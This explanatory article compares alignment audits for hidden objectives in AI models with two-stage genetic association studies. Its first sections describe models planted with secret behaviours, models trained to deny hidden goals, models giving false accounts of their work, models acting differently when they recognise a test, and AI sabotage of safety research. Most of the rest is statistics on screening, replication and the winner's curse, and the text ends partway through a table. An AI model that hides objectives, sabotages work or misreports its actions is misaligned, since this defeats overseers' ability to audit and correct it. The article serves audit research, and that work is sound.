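# Two-stage searches for hidden objectives in AI models: broad screening, then causal confirmation

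## What an alignment audit looks for, and how a two-stage search works

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether an AI model has objectives or behaviours that its developers did not want. Audits exist because developers do not write a language model's goals as code. They design a training process, and the model's behaviour results from it. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training has produced. Much of the resulting behaviour is visible in conversation, but auditors worry more about hidden objectives, which are goals or dispositions that shape a model's behaviour and that the model does not disclose when asked.

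*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models built for testing audits, each with one of 14 such behaviours planted in it. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most replies, while others appear only in a particular context. One model lavishly praises anyone who seems to be a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, but gives everyone else ordinary feedback. An auditor who never mentioned Anthropic could have a long conversation with this model and find nothing wrong.

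An audit is a search through far more possible conversations than anyone can hold, and a careful experiment on even one of them takes time. A common solution is to split the search into two stages. The first, screening, applies a quick test to very many candidates and picks a few. The second, confirmation, tests each of those more thoroughly. It begins with replication, which measures the candidate again on data that wasn't used to select it. The next step is intervention experiments, which change one suspected cause and measure whether the outcome changes. Human geneticists have searched for the origins of common diseases this way since the 2000s, and they have a long record of which findings held up.

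### Why auditors cannot simply ask

The easiest test would be to ask the model directly whether it has a hidden objective. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Spilling the Beans*. They gave the model an ordinary task and a secret one, and told it to keep the second hidden. In one case it had to arrange travel for conference visitors while booking only American Airlines, although those flights cost far more. When asked afterwards, the model denied having a hidden objective every time, for an F1 score of 0. F1 combines the share of real cases caught with the share of accusations that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. They then trained the model on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer had been right. The score rose to 0.98, and questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of the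 details of the secret task.

That is a large improvement from very little training. But the secret was written in the model's instructions, where the model could read it. A model has no such text for a disposition that training has left in its parameters, and it might describe that disposition badly or not at all.

How readily a model confesses also depends on its training history, which an outside auditor may not know. In a blog post on their benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models confessed on about 9% of test prompts if they had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and on about 51% if they had learned it from documents describing the behaviour. After the stronger of two kinds of training against confession, these rates fell to about 1% and 2%. Models also give false self-reports without being trained to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1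 and Mythos 5.1 describes a classifier that checked training episodes for cases where the model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. The rate was 0.18% in the environments that allow a comparison with older models, but the classifier flagged only clear-cut cases, so the true rate is probably higher.

### Three questions to keep apart

Suppose a scan of the model that favours Anthropic researchers turns up one transcript in which it gushes over a mediocre research plan. Language models produce text partly at random, so one gushing reply may be within the normal range, and the auditor needs replies from an ordinary model to compare it with. To check whether the behaviour recurs, the auditor writes new research plans, collects new replies and counts how many gush. Even if many do, the model may be responding to the user's employer, the subject of the plan or a friendly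 tone. To test whether the employer is the cause, the auditor sends the same plan twice and changes only the line about where the user works.

An investigator agent, a language model that autonomously uses a set of tools to question and test another model, solved this case in a similar way. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent a tool that made the target model write the user's side of a conversation. The target produced lines in which the user introduced themselves as an Anthropic researcher. The agent sent those lines back as real messages, got effusive praise, compared it with the normal replies other users got, and drew the right conclusion. But an agent that sees the planted behaviour may still mistake it for an incidental habit of the model, and the post concludes that verifying evidence is harder than finding it.

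### The genetics

A variant is a place in the genome where people differ, most often by a single letter of DNA. In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), geneticists read hundreds of thousands or millions of variants in people with a disease (cases) and people without it (controls). They test each variant for a statistical link with the disease, so they do not have to guess beforehand which genes matter.

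The strength of a link is its effect size, which *Germline genetic profiling in prostate cancer* describes as an odds ratio between cases and controls. In an invented example, if 300 of 1,000 cases and 250 of 1,000 controls carry a variant, the odds are 300 to 700 among the cases and 250 to 750 among the controls, so the odds ratio is about 1.29. A ratio of 1 would mean no link. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Thomas, Casey and colleagues, 2009) reviews calculations indicating that 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls are enough to detect effects of 1.7 to 2.0, while effects of 1.2 or 1.3 need much larger samples.

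Genetic variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to pass from parent to child together, which geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. This makes the search affordable, because researchers can test one variant in place of its neighbours. *Progress and promise in understanding the genetic basis of common diseases* reports that about 500,000 well-chosen variants cover over 80% of the common variation in people of European ancestry. But a harmless variant can show a strong, repeatable link with a disease only because it sits next to a harmful one. Replication will not expose the mistake, since the two variants are also neighbours in the new sample.

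### The counterparts in an audit

The candidates in a behavioural screen are scenarios, which are short descriptions of situations to place the model in, such as a chance to cover up an error. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, is a typical example of how such a screen works. As Anthropic describes it, an auditor model acts out a scenario with the target model. It sends messages, invents tools and their results, and can roll the conversation back to try a different approach. Another language model, the judge, then scores the transcript, a written record of the whole interaction, against a fixed rubric.

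The documentation of the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists over 170 built-in scenarios. Companies' own audits are bigger. For the Mythos 5.1 audit, Anthropic used about 2,100 scenarios and 4,100 investigation sessions. The judge scored every transcript on several dozen dimensions, even those that seemed irrelevant, so a conversation about personal finances also got a score for political propaganda. This makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, and Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models. Anthropic also notes that most sessions are in English and that coverage of very long tasks and groups of cooperating models is limited.

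Petri is a broad screening tool. Anthropic has since integrated it with Bloom, which examines one chosen behaviour in much more depth. This resembles a second stage, but measuring a behaviour more thoroughly does not by itself identify its cause.

A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, has no obvious parallel in DNA. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the company's report on the later Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity connected evaluation awareness to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that the report contains little on whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

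Auditors with access to a model's internals can screen those too. While a model processes text, its layers hold long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rebuild those numbers from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is an SAE feature, and many correspond to a concept that a person can name. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a model with a planted objective of promoting a fictional dessert, Lunaria Mousse. One of the model's features responded most strongly to phrases naming the brand. This feature came first in every run when features were ranked by comparing text that showed the objective with text that did not. That comparison required knowledge that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack.

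Sharkey and colleagues treat any description of what a feature does as a hypothesis until someone has validated it. A feature can be active whenever a behaviour occurs and still have no part in producing it. One way to check is to steer the model, by adding the feature's direction to its activations or subtracting it while the model runs, and see whether the behaviour changes.

### A million tests

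A test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is nothing to find. Most people accept that rate for a single test. But if you test a million genetic variants that have no connection with a disease, about 50,000 will look significant, and a few dozen real associations would be hard to pick out among them.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For a million tests, a level of 0.05 becomes 5 × 10⁻⁸, or one in twenty million, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the scan to about 5%. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits this threshold to Risch and Merikangas. The figure of a million still applies when a study covers more variants, because linkage disequilibrium makes many of the tests near-duplicates. Thomas and colleagues report that the roughly five million common variants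 amount to about one million independent tests in populations of European descent and about two million in those of African descent.

Strictness lowers a test's power, the probability that it detects a real effect. Strictness also favours candidates whose first measurement happened to come out high, so the selected candidates' measured effects are overestimates on average, a bias called the winner's curse.

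The numbers in an audit are similar. If "several dozen" dimensions means forty, 4,100 sessions yield 164,000 scores, and a judge that wrongly gave an alarming score once in a thousand would produce 164 false leads. Feature screens can be larger. Sharkey and colleagues mention a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4, and testing each one at the 0.05 level would produce 800,000 false alarms.

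Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false, is a looser standard than Bonferroni's. An auditor with time to follow up twenty leads may accept five false ones, a share of 0.25. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) found much higher rates for current methods. Over three test cases, the average rate was 0.67 for models' own reports of their behaviour and 0.53 for the findings of an investigator agent. The rate for self-reports ranged from 0.35 in the easiest case to 0.94 in the hardest.

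### Rare targets

Even a good test gives mostly wrong alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Take a screen that catches 90% of bad models and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and apply it to 10,000 models of which one in a hundred is bad. It flags 90 of the 100 bad models. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Of the 585 flags, 90 are right, or about 15%. In general, if *b* is the share of bad models, *s* the share of them that the screen catches and *f* the share of good models that it wrongly flags, then

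share of flags that are right = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The share of an auditor's flags that are right depends heavily on *b*, even when the auditor's error rates stay the same. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people reviewed records of AI research, about half of which contained deliberate sabotage. They flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 honest ones, so 64% of their flags were right. If they had the same error rates but only one case in a hundred were sabotaged, 1.6% of their flags would be right. The paper presents this as an illustration, since people who expected sabotage to be rare might well judge differently.

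A second test removes most of the false positives. If the 585 flagged models go through another test with the same error rates, it flags 81 of the bad ones and about 25 of the good ones, so roughly 77% of the remaining flags are correct. This works only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. Scoring the old transcripts again with the same judge would mostly reproduce the old errors, so replication needs fresh data.

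Thomas and colleagues set out an order of work for genetics in which discovery is followed by exact replication in a similar population, and then by fine-mapping (the search for the causal variant within a region) and experiments on what the genes do. An audit can follow the same order.

| Stage | In genetics | In an alignment audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing candidates | Variants across the whole genome | Scenarios, or a model's internal features |
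| Screen | GWAS: compare each variant's frequency in cases and controls | Judge scores every transcript, or a ranking picks out features unusually active in suspect text |
| Replication | Same variants, similar methods, new people | Same suspected behaviour, new prompts, fresh replies |
| Narrowing down | Fine-mapping among variants inherited together | Varied scenarios that separate details which occurred together |
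| Intervention experiment | Laboratory work that alters a gene and measures the result | One changed detail in a scenario, or steering of one feature |

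## Theory: splitting a fixed budget between a scan and a follow-up

Geneticists first split their searches into stages to save money. Genotyping a person means reading which version of each variant they carry. In the early 2000s, doing this for hundreds of thousands of variants in thousands of people was very expensive, and almost all of the money went on variants unrelated to the disease being studied. Satagopan and Elston (2003), in *Optimal two-stage genotyping in population-based association studies*, proposed genotyping every variant in only some of the people, discarding the variants that looked unpromising, and genotyping the other people on the few variants left. They calculated that this typically costs half as much as a one-stage study, which genotypes everyone on every variant.

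The size of the saving depends on how many people go into stage 1, how many variants go forward, and what the researchers do with the stage 1 data at the end, where the obvious choice is a poor one.

### The design step by step

*Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (Skol, Scott and colleagues, 2006) compares two ways of analysing such a study. One of its examples has 1,000 cases, 1,000 controls and 300,000 variants. The researchers put a share of these people, π, into stage 1 and genotype them on a chip, a mass-produced device that reads a fixed set of variants. For each variant they calculate z1, the difference in frequency between cases and controls divided by its standard error. This statistic varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 if the variant has no link with the disease, and around some other value if it does.

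The researchers keep the variants with a large z1 in either direction. About 10% of unrelated variants have a z1 more than 1.645 from zero by chance, so a threshold of 1.645 keeps roughly 30,000 of the 300,000. The researchers then genotype the remaining people on those variants only, usually with a custom panel, and calculate z2 from the new data in the same way.

At this point they could treat stage 2 as a replication study and ask whether z2 is significant by itself, which was the standard strategy when Skol and colleagues wrote. The alternative is joint analysis, which pools the two results:

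z_joint = √π · z1 + √(1 − π) · z2

The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so for an unrelated variant z_joint has a standard deviation of 1, like any other z. If a real effect would give an average z of μ in the full sample, stage 1 gives √π · μ on average and stage 2 gives √(1 − π) · μ, because z grows with the square root of the number of people. The formula then gives πμ + (1 − π)μ = μ, so for the variants carried forward, the pooled statistic is as large on average as in a one-stage study.

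Both strategies must keep the chance of any false positive in the whole study at 5%. Stage 2 alone tests 30,000 variants, so its significance level is 0.05 divided by 30,000. If z2 must also have the same sign as z1, the threshold is 4.65. Joint analysis reuses the data that selected the variants, so it must correct for all 300,000, and its threshold is about 5.23. The exact figure is slightly lower because an unrelated variant must also pass the stage 1 threshold.

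In real data, linkage disequilibrium complicates this calculation. In a one-stage study, researchers can account for it by shuffling the labels "case" and "control" many times and recording how extreme the best variant looks by chance. Thomas and colleagues explain that this method fails with two stages because each shuffle would select different variants in stage 1, and nobody has genotyped those variants in the stage 2 people. They describe two workarounds, both of which use the fully genotyped stage 1 people to simulate the whole study.

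### Why pooling beats a separate second test

Joint analysis has a higher threshold than analysis of stage 2 alone, but it still has far more power. Skol and colleagues consider a variant with a relative risk of 1.40, split the people evenly between the stages and carry 10% of variants forward. In their results table, as corrected in March 2006, joint analysis has a power of 0.75 and stage 2 alone has 0.31. A one-stage study of the same people also has a power of 0.75, so joint analysis loses almost no power while doing 55% of the genotyping.

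The 0.31 is easy to reproduce. In the one-stage study the threshold is 5.23, and a power of 0.75 means that z exceeds it three times in four, so the average z must be 0.67 above the threshold, at 5.90. With half the people, the average is 5.90 × √0.5, or 4.17. That is far above the stage 1 threshold of 1.645, and the variant passes with probability 0.994. It is below the stage 2 threshold of 4.65, and the variant passes with probability 0.316. The probability of passing both stages is 0.994 × 0.316, or 0.31.

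Stage 2 alone does badly because it ignores how far a variant cleared the stage 1 threshold. For example, a variant with a z1 of 4.5 and a z2 of 3.5 has a z_joint of 5.66, so joint analysis accepts it, but stage 2 alone rejects it. Stage 2 alone accepts a variant with a z1 of 1.7, which barely passes stage 1, and a z2 of 4.7, although the overall evidence for it is weaker (z_joint = 4.53).

Skol and colleagues found that joint analysis almost always has more power than analysis of stage 2 alone, even when the effect size differs between the stages. They recommend it for every two-stage study, especially when stage 1 has at least 30% of the people and at least 1% of the variants go forward. The advantage is smaller when most of the people are in stage 2. With 30% of the people in stage 1 and 5% of the variants carried forward, joint analysis has a power of 0.72, compared with about 0.60 for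 stage 2 alone by the same arithmetic as above. This design requires 34% of the genotyping of a one-stage study (30% in stage 1, plus 5% of the remaining 70%).

### What the screen loses

A variant that fails stage 1 gets no second measurement, so the power of the whole study cannot exceed the probability of passing stage 1. If the researchers in the example put only 10% of the people into stage 1 and carried 1% of the variants forward, the average z1 for the real effect would be 1.87, against a threshold of 2.58. The effect would pass stage 1 only 24% of the time, so the study's power could not exceed 24%, however many people were added to stage 2.

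Rohlfs, Taylor and colleagues (2007), in *One-stage design is empirically more powerful than two-stage design*, show the same loss in a simulated study of 1,500 families and 9,187 variants. Their two-stage method ranks the variants with a test that compares families with each other, then runs a second test on the top ten, which looks at what parents passed on to their children. In one simulated data set, a variant next to a causal site came 457th in the first test, so the method discarded it, although it would have come 2nd in the second test. Another such variant came 1,257th in the first test and would have come 5th in the second. A one-stage method that added the two tests together ranked these variants 3rd and 16th, though neither reached the threshold for significance.

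The stage at which a study loses most of its power depends on whether it can recruit more people. *Design and Analysis Issues in Genomewide Association Scans*, a set of slides by Thomas, Buckley and colleagues, describes a design that minimizes cost with no limit on recruitment. A real effect passes stage 1 with probability 0.907, and if it does, it passes the final test with probability 0.987, so nearly nine-tenths of the missed effects are missed in stage 1. This makes sense because a person in stage 2 costs much less than a person in stage 1, and the researchers can add people in stage 2 until the final test almost never misses a real effect.

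Stanhope and Skol (2012), in *Improved Minimum Cost and Maximum Power Two Stage Genome-Wide Association Study Designs*, looked at studies with a fixed number of patients and found the reverse. The cheapest designs generally had more power in stage 1 than in stage 2. When researchers cannot add people, the final threshold is the hard one to pass, so the screen has to let nearly every real effect through, as it did in the even split above, where 99.4% passed.

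### How prices set the split

The price of a genotype differs between the stages. A chip reads each variant very cheaply because it reads so many at once, and a custom panel costs more per variant. Let *M* be the number of variants on the chip, *m* the number carried forward, and *r* the price of one stage 2 genotype relative to one in stage 1. Averaged over everyone in the study, the cost per person is then

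cost = π*M* + (1 − π)*mr*

Thomas and colleagues report that in 2006 Wang and co-workers calculated the cheapest design for a chip with 500,000 variants and a price ratio of about 17.5. The design puts 30% of the people into stage 1 and carries forward about 1,850 variants, or 0.37%. Stage 1 takes 87% of the spending, and the whole study costs 40% as much as a one-stage study with the same power.

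The formula reproduces the 87%. Stage 1 costs 0.3 × 500,000, or 150,000 units per person, and stage 2 costs 0.7 × 1,850 × 17.5, or about 22,700. Together they come to 35% of the 500,000 units per person that a one-stage study would cost. The published figure is 40% because the two-stage study needs more people to reach the same power, about 16% more, working backwards from these numbers. Thomas and colleagues warn that the cheapest designs can need considerably larger samples, but say that a nearly optimal design keeps much of the saving with only slightly more people than a one-stage study. These costs cover only genotyping, so the saving is smaller if patients are expensive to recruit.

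The best way to split the budget depends on the ratio of stage 2 prices to stage 1 prices. At a ratio of 17.5, moving 1% of the people from stage 2 into stage 1 costs as much as carrying about 380 more variants forward. At a ratio of 100, the same move costs as much as carrying 45 more. As stage 2 gets more expensive, it makes sense to spend more on the screen and carry fewer variants forward.

Wang and co-workers' second calculation has this pattern. They assumed that researchers would test five additional neighbours of every variant carried forward, making each about six times as expensive to follow up. The best share of people to include in stage 1 rose from 30% to 49%, the share of variants carried forward fell from 0.37% to 0.05%, and stage 1 took 95% of the spending.

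Differences in price also explain why published rules of thumb disagree so much. Satagopan, Venkatraman and Begg (2004), in *Two-stage designs for gene-disease association studies with sample size constraints*, recommended putting 50% of the people into stage 1 and carrying 10% of the variants forward, which cuts the number of genotypes by 45% with little loss of power. But it cuts the cost by 45% only if all genotypes cost the same. If a genotype costs 17.5 times as much in stage 2 as in stage 1, this design costs more than genotyping everyone for every variant at the stage 1 price.

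The table shows three designs for the 2,000 people and relative risk of 1.40 used by Skol and colleagues. Each cost is a percentage of what a one-stage study of the same people would cost. The first two power values are Skol and colleagues' results, and the other figures are calculated from the formulas above.

| People in stage 1 | Variants carried forward | Chance that the real effect passes stage 1 | Power of joint analysis | Cost if all genotypes cost the same | Cost at a price ratio of 17.5 |
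| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 99% | 0.75 | 55% | 138% |
| 30% | 5% | 90% | 0.72 | 34% | 91% |
| 30% | 0.37% | 63% | about 0.56 | 30% | 35% |

The last row uses Wang and co-workers' shares and loses a lot of power here because 2,000 people are too few for such a strict screen. In their own calculation, they assume enough people for 91% of real effects to pass. A group that copies the shares without the sample size gets the low price but misses many real effects.

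Satagopan and Elston found that the best two-stage procedure does not depend on the effect size and, when there are many variants, hardly depends on the number of real effects. Researchers can therefore choose how to split the budget before they know either, though they still need a rough idea of the effect size to decide how many people to recruit.

In practice, researchers often have a fixed budget and want the most power it can buy. Stanhope and Skol took designs with a power of 78%, cut their budgets and recalculated the best split. In one set of calculations, a stage 2 genotype cost ten times as much as a stage 1 genotype. Halving the budget then reduced the best achievable power to 44% with equal numbers of cases and controls, and to 68% with eight controls per case. With less money, the best designs put fewer people into stage 1 and carried fewer variants forward, which left a larger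 group to test each one.

Stanhope and Skol also showed that the ratio of cases to controls can differ between the two stages. When controls outnumber cases, using a larger share of the cases than of the controls in stage 1 lowers the cost, by up to 40% compared with the best design that uses equal shares.

### Choosing what to carry forward

The screen so far ranks variants only by the strength of their statistical link, and the causal variant may be far down the list. Thomas and colleagues add that if some results come from bias, such as a genotyping error that affects cases more than controls, the most significant findings are the most likely to be false. A systematic error can produce a larger z than any real effect in the study.

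Researchers usually know something about the variants beforehand. A variant is more likely to matter than one picked at random if it lies inside a gene, in a stretch of DNA that has changed little during evolution, or in a region that earlier family studies linked to the disease. Geneticists often use such facts informally at the end of a study to decide which results to pursue, but they can also build them into the selection.

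One way to do this is to multiply each variant's significance level by a weight, with the weights averaging 1 so that the overall rate of false positives stays the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers give a weight of 5 to a favoured tenth of the 300,000 variants and 0.56 to the rest. In the one-stage version of Skol and colleagues' study, the power to find the real effect rises from 0.75 to 0.84 if it is among the favoured variants, and falls to 0.71 if it is not. Thomas and colleagues report the same asymmetry from published work on weighting, in which well-chosen information improved power substantially and uninformative weights reduced it relatively little.

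With fixed weights, researchers must decide in advance how much each kind of information should count. A hierarchical model estimates this from the data instead. In the version that Thomas, Buckley and colleagues present, facts about a variant can change both the estimated probability that it has an effect and the expected size of that effect. In simulations, this model ranked variants better when at least some of the facts were strongly predictive, even if nobody knew which ones. When the facts carried little or no information, the plain ranking did best.

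Thomas and colleagues argue that stage 2 gains little from genotyping the neighbours of every variant carried forward to look for the causal variant itself. Neighbours help only when the selected variant is a weak stand-in for the causal one. They add nothing if it is a perfect stand-in, and if it is a false alarm, there is no causal variant nearby to find. As an invented example, suppose that 500,000 variants include 20 perfect stand-ins, which pass the screen 90% of the time, and 10 weak ones, which pass half the time. A screen at the 0.0037 level then carries forward 18 perfect stand-ins, 5 weak ones and 1,850 false alarms, so the extra genotyping is useful for only 5 of the 1,873 variants.

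The extra tests also require a stricter correction for multiple testing, which can cancel any gain in power, and any new association among the neighbours would itself need confirming. Thomas and colleagues would therefore search only the regions that still look interesting after both stages are complete.

### The return to one stage

By 2009, when Thomas and colleagues wrote, many groups were giving up two-stage designs and genotyping everyone on the full chip, mainly because chips had become much cheaper and the price of custom panels had not fallen as much. If each variant costs 17.5 times as much to genotype on a custom panel as on a chip, a custom panel of about 28,600 variants costs as much per person as a 500,000-variant chip. If the chip's price halves and the custom price stays the same, the break-even point drops to about 14,300 variants.

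The Southern California Children's Health Study, an air pollution study, came close to such a point. Its researchers wanted to find genes that affect asthma and lung development, including genes whose effects depend on traffic pollution or second-hand smoke, or differ between Hispanic and non-Hispanic children. Each question would have needed its own set of variants in stage 2. To have a reasonable chance of answering them all, the researchers would have needed a custom panel of at least 12,000 variants, which would have cost nearly as much as the full chip. They therefore used the full chip for everyone.

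Researchers can also use the data from a full scan to answer questions they hadn't thought of at the start, whereas a two-stage study has no stage 2 data on the variants it discarded. Using one chip throughout is quicker and simplifies quality control. The effects geneticists were finding were mostly small, so they wanted to scan as many people as they could. Most of the 13 centres in STAMPEED, a consortium studying heart, lung and blood disorders, chose a one-stage design.

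Once the data exist, staging the analysis saves no money and can reduce power. In the study by Rohlfs and colleagues, the families were already fully genotyped. For the variant that was easiest to detect, the two-stage method had a power of 0.66, against 0.85 for the one-stage method that added the two tests together. The two-stage method needed a smaller correction for multiple testing, because its final test covered only ten variants. In their simulations this did not make up for the variants lost in the screen, contrary to what they say is a common belief. The two-stage method does have an advantage that these simulations could not show, which is that its final test compares relatives and so is not biased by differences in ancestry between families.

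Two-stage designs become useful again whenever the full measurement is too expensive to use on everyone. Thomas and colleagues expected this to happen with whole-genome sequencing, which reads all of a person's DNA and in 2009 cost far too much to use on the tens of thousands of people needed to search for rare variants. By the same reasoning, if an auditor's budget covers a thorough test of a model's behaviour on every scenario, a rough screen beforehand only loses real cases.

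### Does joint analysis make replication unnecessary?

Skol and colleagues' result could be read as a reason to skip replication, since holding people back for a separate second test seems wasteful if pooling the data works better. The issue became more pressing when researchers returned to one-stage studies, because those studies have no second group and some leading journals required a replication sample before publishing an association.

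Thomas and colleagues reply that both stages are part of discovery, so the second does not count as replication of the first. Together they do what a one-stage study does, but more cheaply. Replication comes afterwards, in people who took no part in either stage. On this view, joint analysis does not replace replication, which a one-stage study needs as much as a two-stage study does.

Splitting one sample in half and requiring a significant result in each half is a poor substitute. Thomas and colleagues point out that it has less power than a single test of the whole sample at the equivalent significance level. In Skol and colleagues' example, requiring a significance level of about 0.0004 in both halves gives the same false-positive rate as the one-stage threshold, but power drops from 0.75 to about 0.55. The halves also come from the same population and use the same methods, so a mistake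 in the methods can produce the same false result in both.

Joint analysis protects against chance, but it carries any systematic error from stage 1 into the pooled statistic. Suppose a genotyping fault gives a harmless variant a z1 of 8 in an even split, and stage 2, run on different equipment, gives a z2 of 0. The z_joint is 5.66, which is above the threshold, although the new data show no effect. A test of the stage 2 data alone would have rejected the variant. Researchers who use joint analysis should therefore also look at z2 separately to check for bias.

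Some designs reduce this risk by changing the method between stages. Thomas and colleagues describe a study of breast and colorectal cancer that compares patients with unrelated people in stage 1 and with their siblings or cousins in stage 2. Differences in ancestry can create false associations in stage 1, which stage 2 filters out.

Independent replication is also necessary because the winner's curse affects the surviving variants, whichever analysis selected them. Thomas and colleagues count a finding as replicated if it is significant again in the same direction. The significance threshold can be much less strict than in the scan because only a few variants are left to test.

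They distinguish replication from generalization, which tests whether the association also holds in other populations or for related diseases. A replication sample should resemble the original as closely as possible, while a test of generalization needs people who differ from it. If researchers use whatever data set is at hand and find no association, they cannot tell whether the first result was false or the new population is different.

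Replication became harder as genetic studies grew. In *Examining the current standards for genetic discovery and replication*, Huffman (2018) observes that studies based on the largest biobanks, which hold genetic and health data on very large numbers of people, often have no replication sample available or only one too small to have adequate power. Huffman argues that geneticists need alternatives to strict statistical replication until better samples exist. Replication is easier for auditors of AI models, because they can collect new replies from a model whenever they are willing to pay for the computing time.

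## The replication record: how far first estimates shrank in new samples

Before genome-wide scans became affordable, geneticists picked a few genes that seemed likely to matter for a disease and compared variants in them between patients and healthy people. Each of these candidate-gene studies ran only a few tests, so geneticists did not apply the correction for a million tests that genome-wide scans require. Many of the studies also had small samples.

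By 2002 the replication record of genetic association studies looked poor. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn, Lohmueller and colleagues, 2002) counted more than 600 reported links between common variants and diseases. Of the 166 studied at least three times, only 6 replicated consistently, though well over half of the other 160 were found again at least once. *Replication validity of genetic association studies* (Ioannidis, Ntzani and colleagues, 2001) pooled 370 studies of 36 associations and found that studies of the same association disagreed significantly.

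Either weak but real effects or false associations could produce this pattern. If an effect is real and five later studies each have a power of 20%, the chance that at least one finds it is 67%, and the chance that all five do is 0.03%. If there is no effect, the chance that at least one of five tests at the 0.05 level comes out positive is 23%, and positive results will make up a larger share of published results if researchers tend not to publish negative ones. Researchers needed much larger samples to tell the two explanations apart.

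### The depression genes

Researchers did more of this work on depression than on most conditions. The review *Major Depressive Disorder* counts over 1,500 studies of more than 200 candidate genes, with conflicting results. The favourite candidate was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants act on. When the direct link between a variant of this gene and depression failed to replicate, some researchers proposed that the variant matters only in people who have lived through stressful events, and others studied different variants of the gene. Studies of such gene-environment effects from 2000 to 2009 had a median sample of 345 people. In these studies, 96% of new claims were statistically significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts.

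In 2019 geneticists tested the 18 most studied depression genes in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, using a preregistered analysis plan. For 16 of the genes, most earlier work had focused on one variant. Only one of those 16 variants passed even a lenient significance threshold, and each copy of it changed a score for current symptoms by less than 2%. None had an effect that depended on trauma or poverty. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes, although *DRD2* showed a link in one of the two data sets.

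The earlier positive findings for the candidate genes were almost certainly false. Defenders of those genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely, but the geneticists used the same measures and easily detected the effect of childhood trauma, which raised the odds of depression by a factor of about 1.66. They also simulated much worse data by assigning half of the diagnoses at random, and still had close to 100% power to detect effects large enough for a study of 1,000 people to find.

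They then tried to replicate the 16 strongest signals from a genome-wide scan for depression, and three passed. That was within the expected range of two to seven, because the effects were so small that a typical signal had a 14% chance of passing. A count of successful replications means little without an estimate of how many to expect.

By August 2008, genome-wide scans had confirmed 41 associations from earlier candidate-gene studies, with p-values below 10⁻⁷. The median odds ratio was 2.91 for the 22 that concerned a yes-or-no trait, such as having a disease, compared with 1.30 for the new associations those scans discovered. Small studies of well-chosen genes could find large effects, but most common variants have small effects.

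### What counts as a replication

Part of the confusion came from loose definitions of replication. Researchers first reported a link between the gene *DTNBP1* and schizophrenia in Irish families. European studies then "confirmed" it, but each found the link with different variants in the gene. With dozens of variants to choose from, a group can often find one that looks significant.

*Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (NCI-NHGRI Working Group on Replication in Association Studies, 2007) proposed stricter criteria. A replication study should measure the same trait, or a very similar one, in a similar population. It should test the same genetic variant or a nearly perfect stand-in, first with the original study's statistical model, and find an effect of similar size in the same direction. Researchers should label any added variants as new, because an association with one of them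 is a new discovery that needs its own replication.

The working group set equally strict standards for failed replications. The sample had to be large enough to detect the proposed effect, and the trait and population had to match those in the original study. The group urged journals to accept such negative results, which researchers had trouble publishing, and praised a set of papers in *The American Journal of Human Genetics* that failed to replicate a genome-wide study of Parkinson's disease.

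"Similar size" is the hardest criterion to apply, because the first estimate of a new finding is usually too high, an effect called the winner's curse.

### Why first estimates are too high

Suppose a variant's z has a true average of μ and a standard deviation of 1, and researchers report the variant only if z exceeds a threshold c. Write φ for the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ for the area to the left of it. The researchers report the variant with probability 1 − Φ(c − μ). The average amount by which a reported z exceeds μ is the integral of *x*φ(*x*) from c − μ upwards, divided by that probability. Since the derivative of φ(*x*) is −*x*φ(*x*), the integral equals φ(c − μ), so

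average reported z = μ + φ(c − μ) / (1 − Φ(c − μ))

This is very slightly inaccurate for a two-sided test, which also reports a z below −c, but that almost never happens when μ is well above zero.

The genome-wide level of 5 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a c of 5.45. A variant with a true average z of 7 passes 94% of the time, and its reported z then averages 7.1, or 2% too high. A variant with a true average of 4 passes only 7% of the time, and its reported z then averages 5.9, or 47% too high. A variant with a true average of 3 hardly ever passes, but its reported z averages 5.8 when it does, nearly double the true value. Weak effects are therefore inflated most, and a reader who sees a z just under 6 can't tell whether the true value is 3, 4 or 5. The threshold alone causes this winner's curse, even if nobody makes a mistake, and it applies equally to the misbehaviour rate in whichever audit scenarios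 scored worst.

Larger samples reduce the bias because μ grows with the square root of the number of people. Quadrupling the sample raises a μ of 4 to 8, where the bias is negligible.

### Ten psoriasis variants

Zhou and Wright (2015), in *The projack*, give an example with unusually good follow-up. Researchers scanned about 480,000 variants in 1,350 people with psoriasis, a skin disease, and 1,400 controls, then measured the promising variants again in 5,000 new cases and 5,000 new controls. The table lists ten of these variants by nearest gene. The last column is calculated from the two odds ratios on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no effect.

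| Nearest gene | z in the scan | Odds ratio in the scan | Odds ratio in the new sample | Share of the effect that remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *HLA-B* | 15.34 | 2.79 | 2.64 | 95% |
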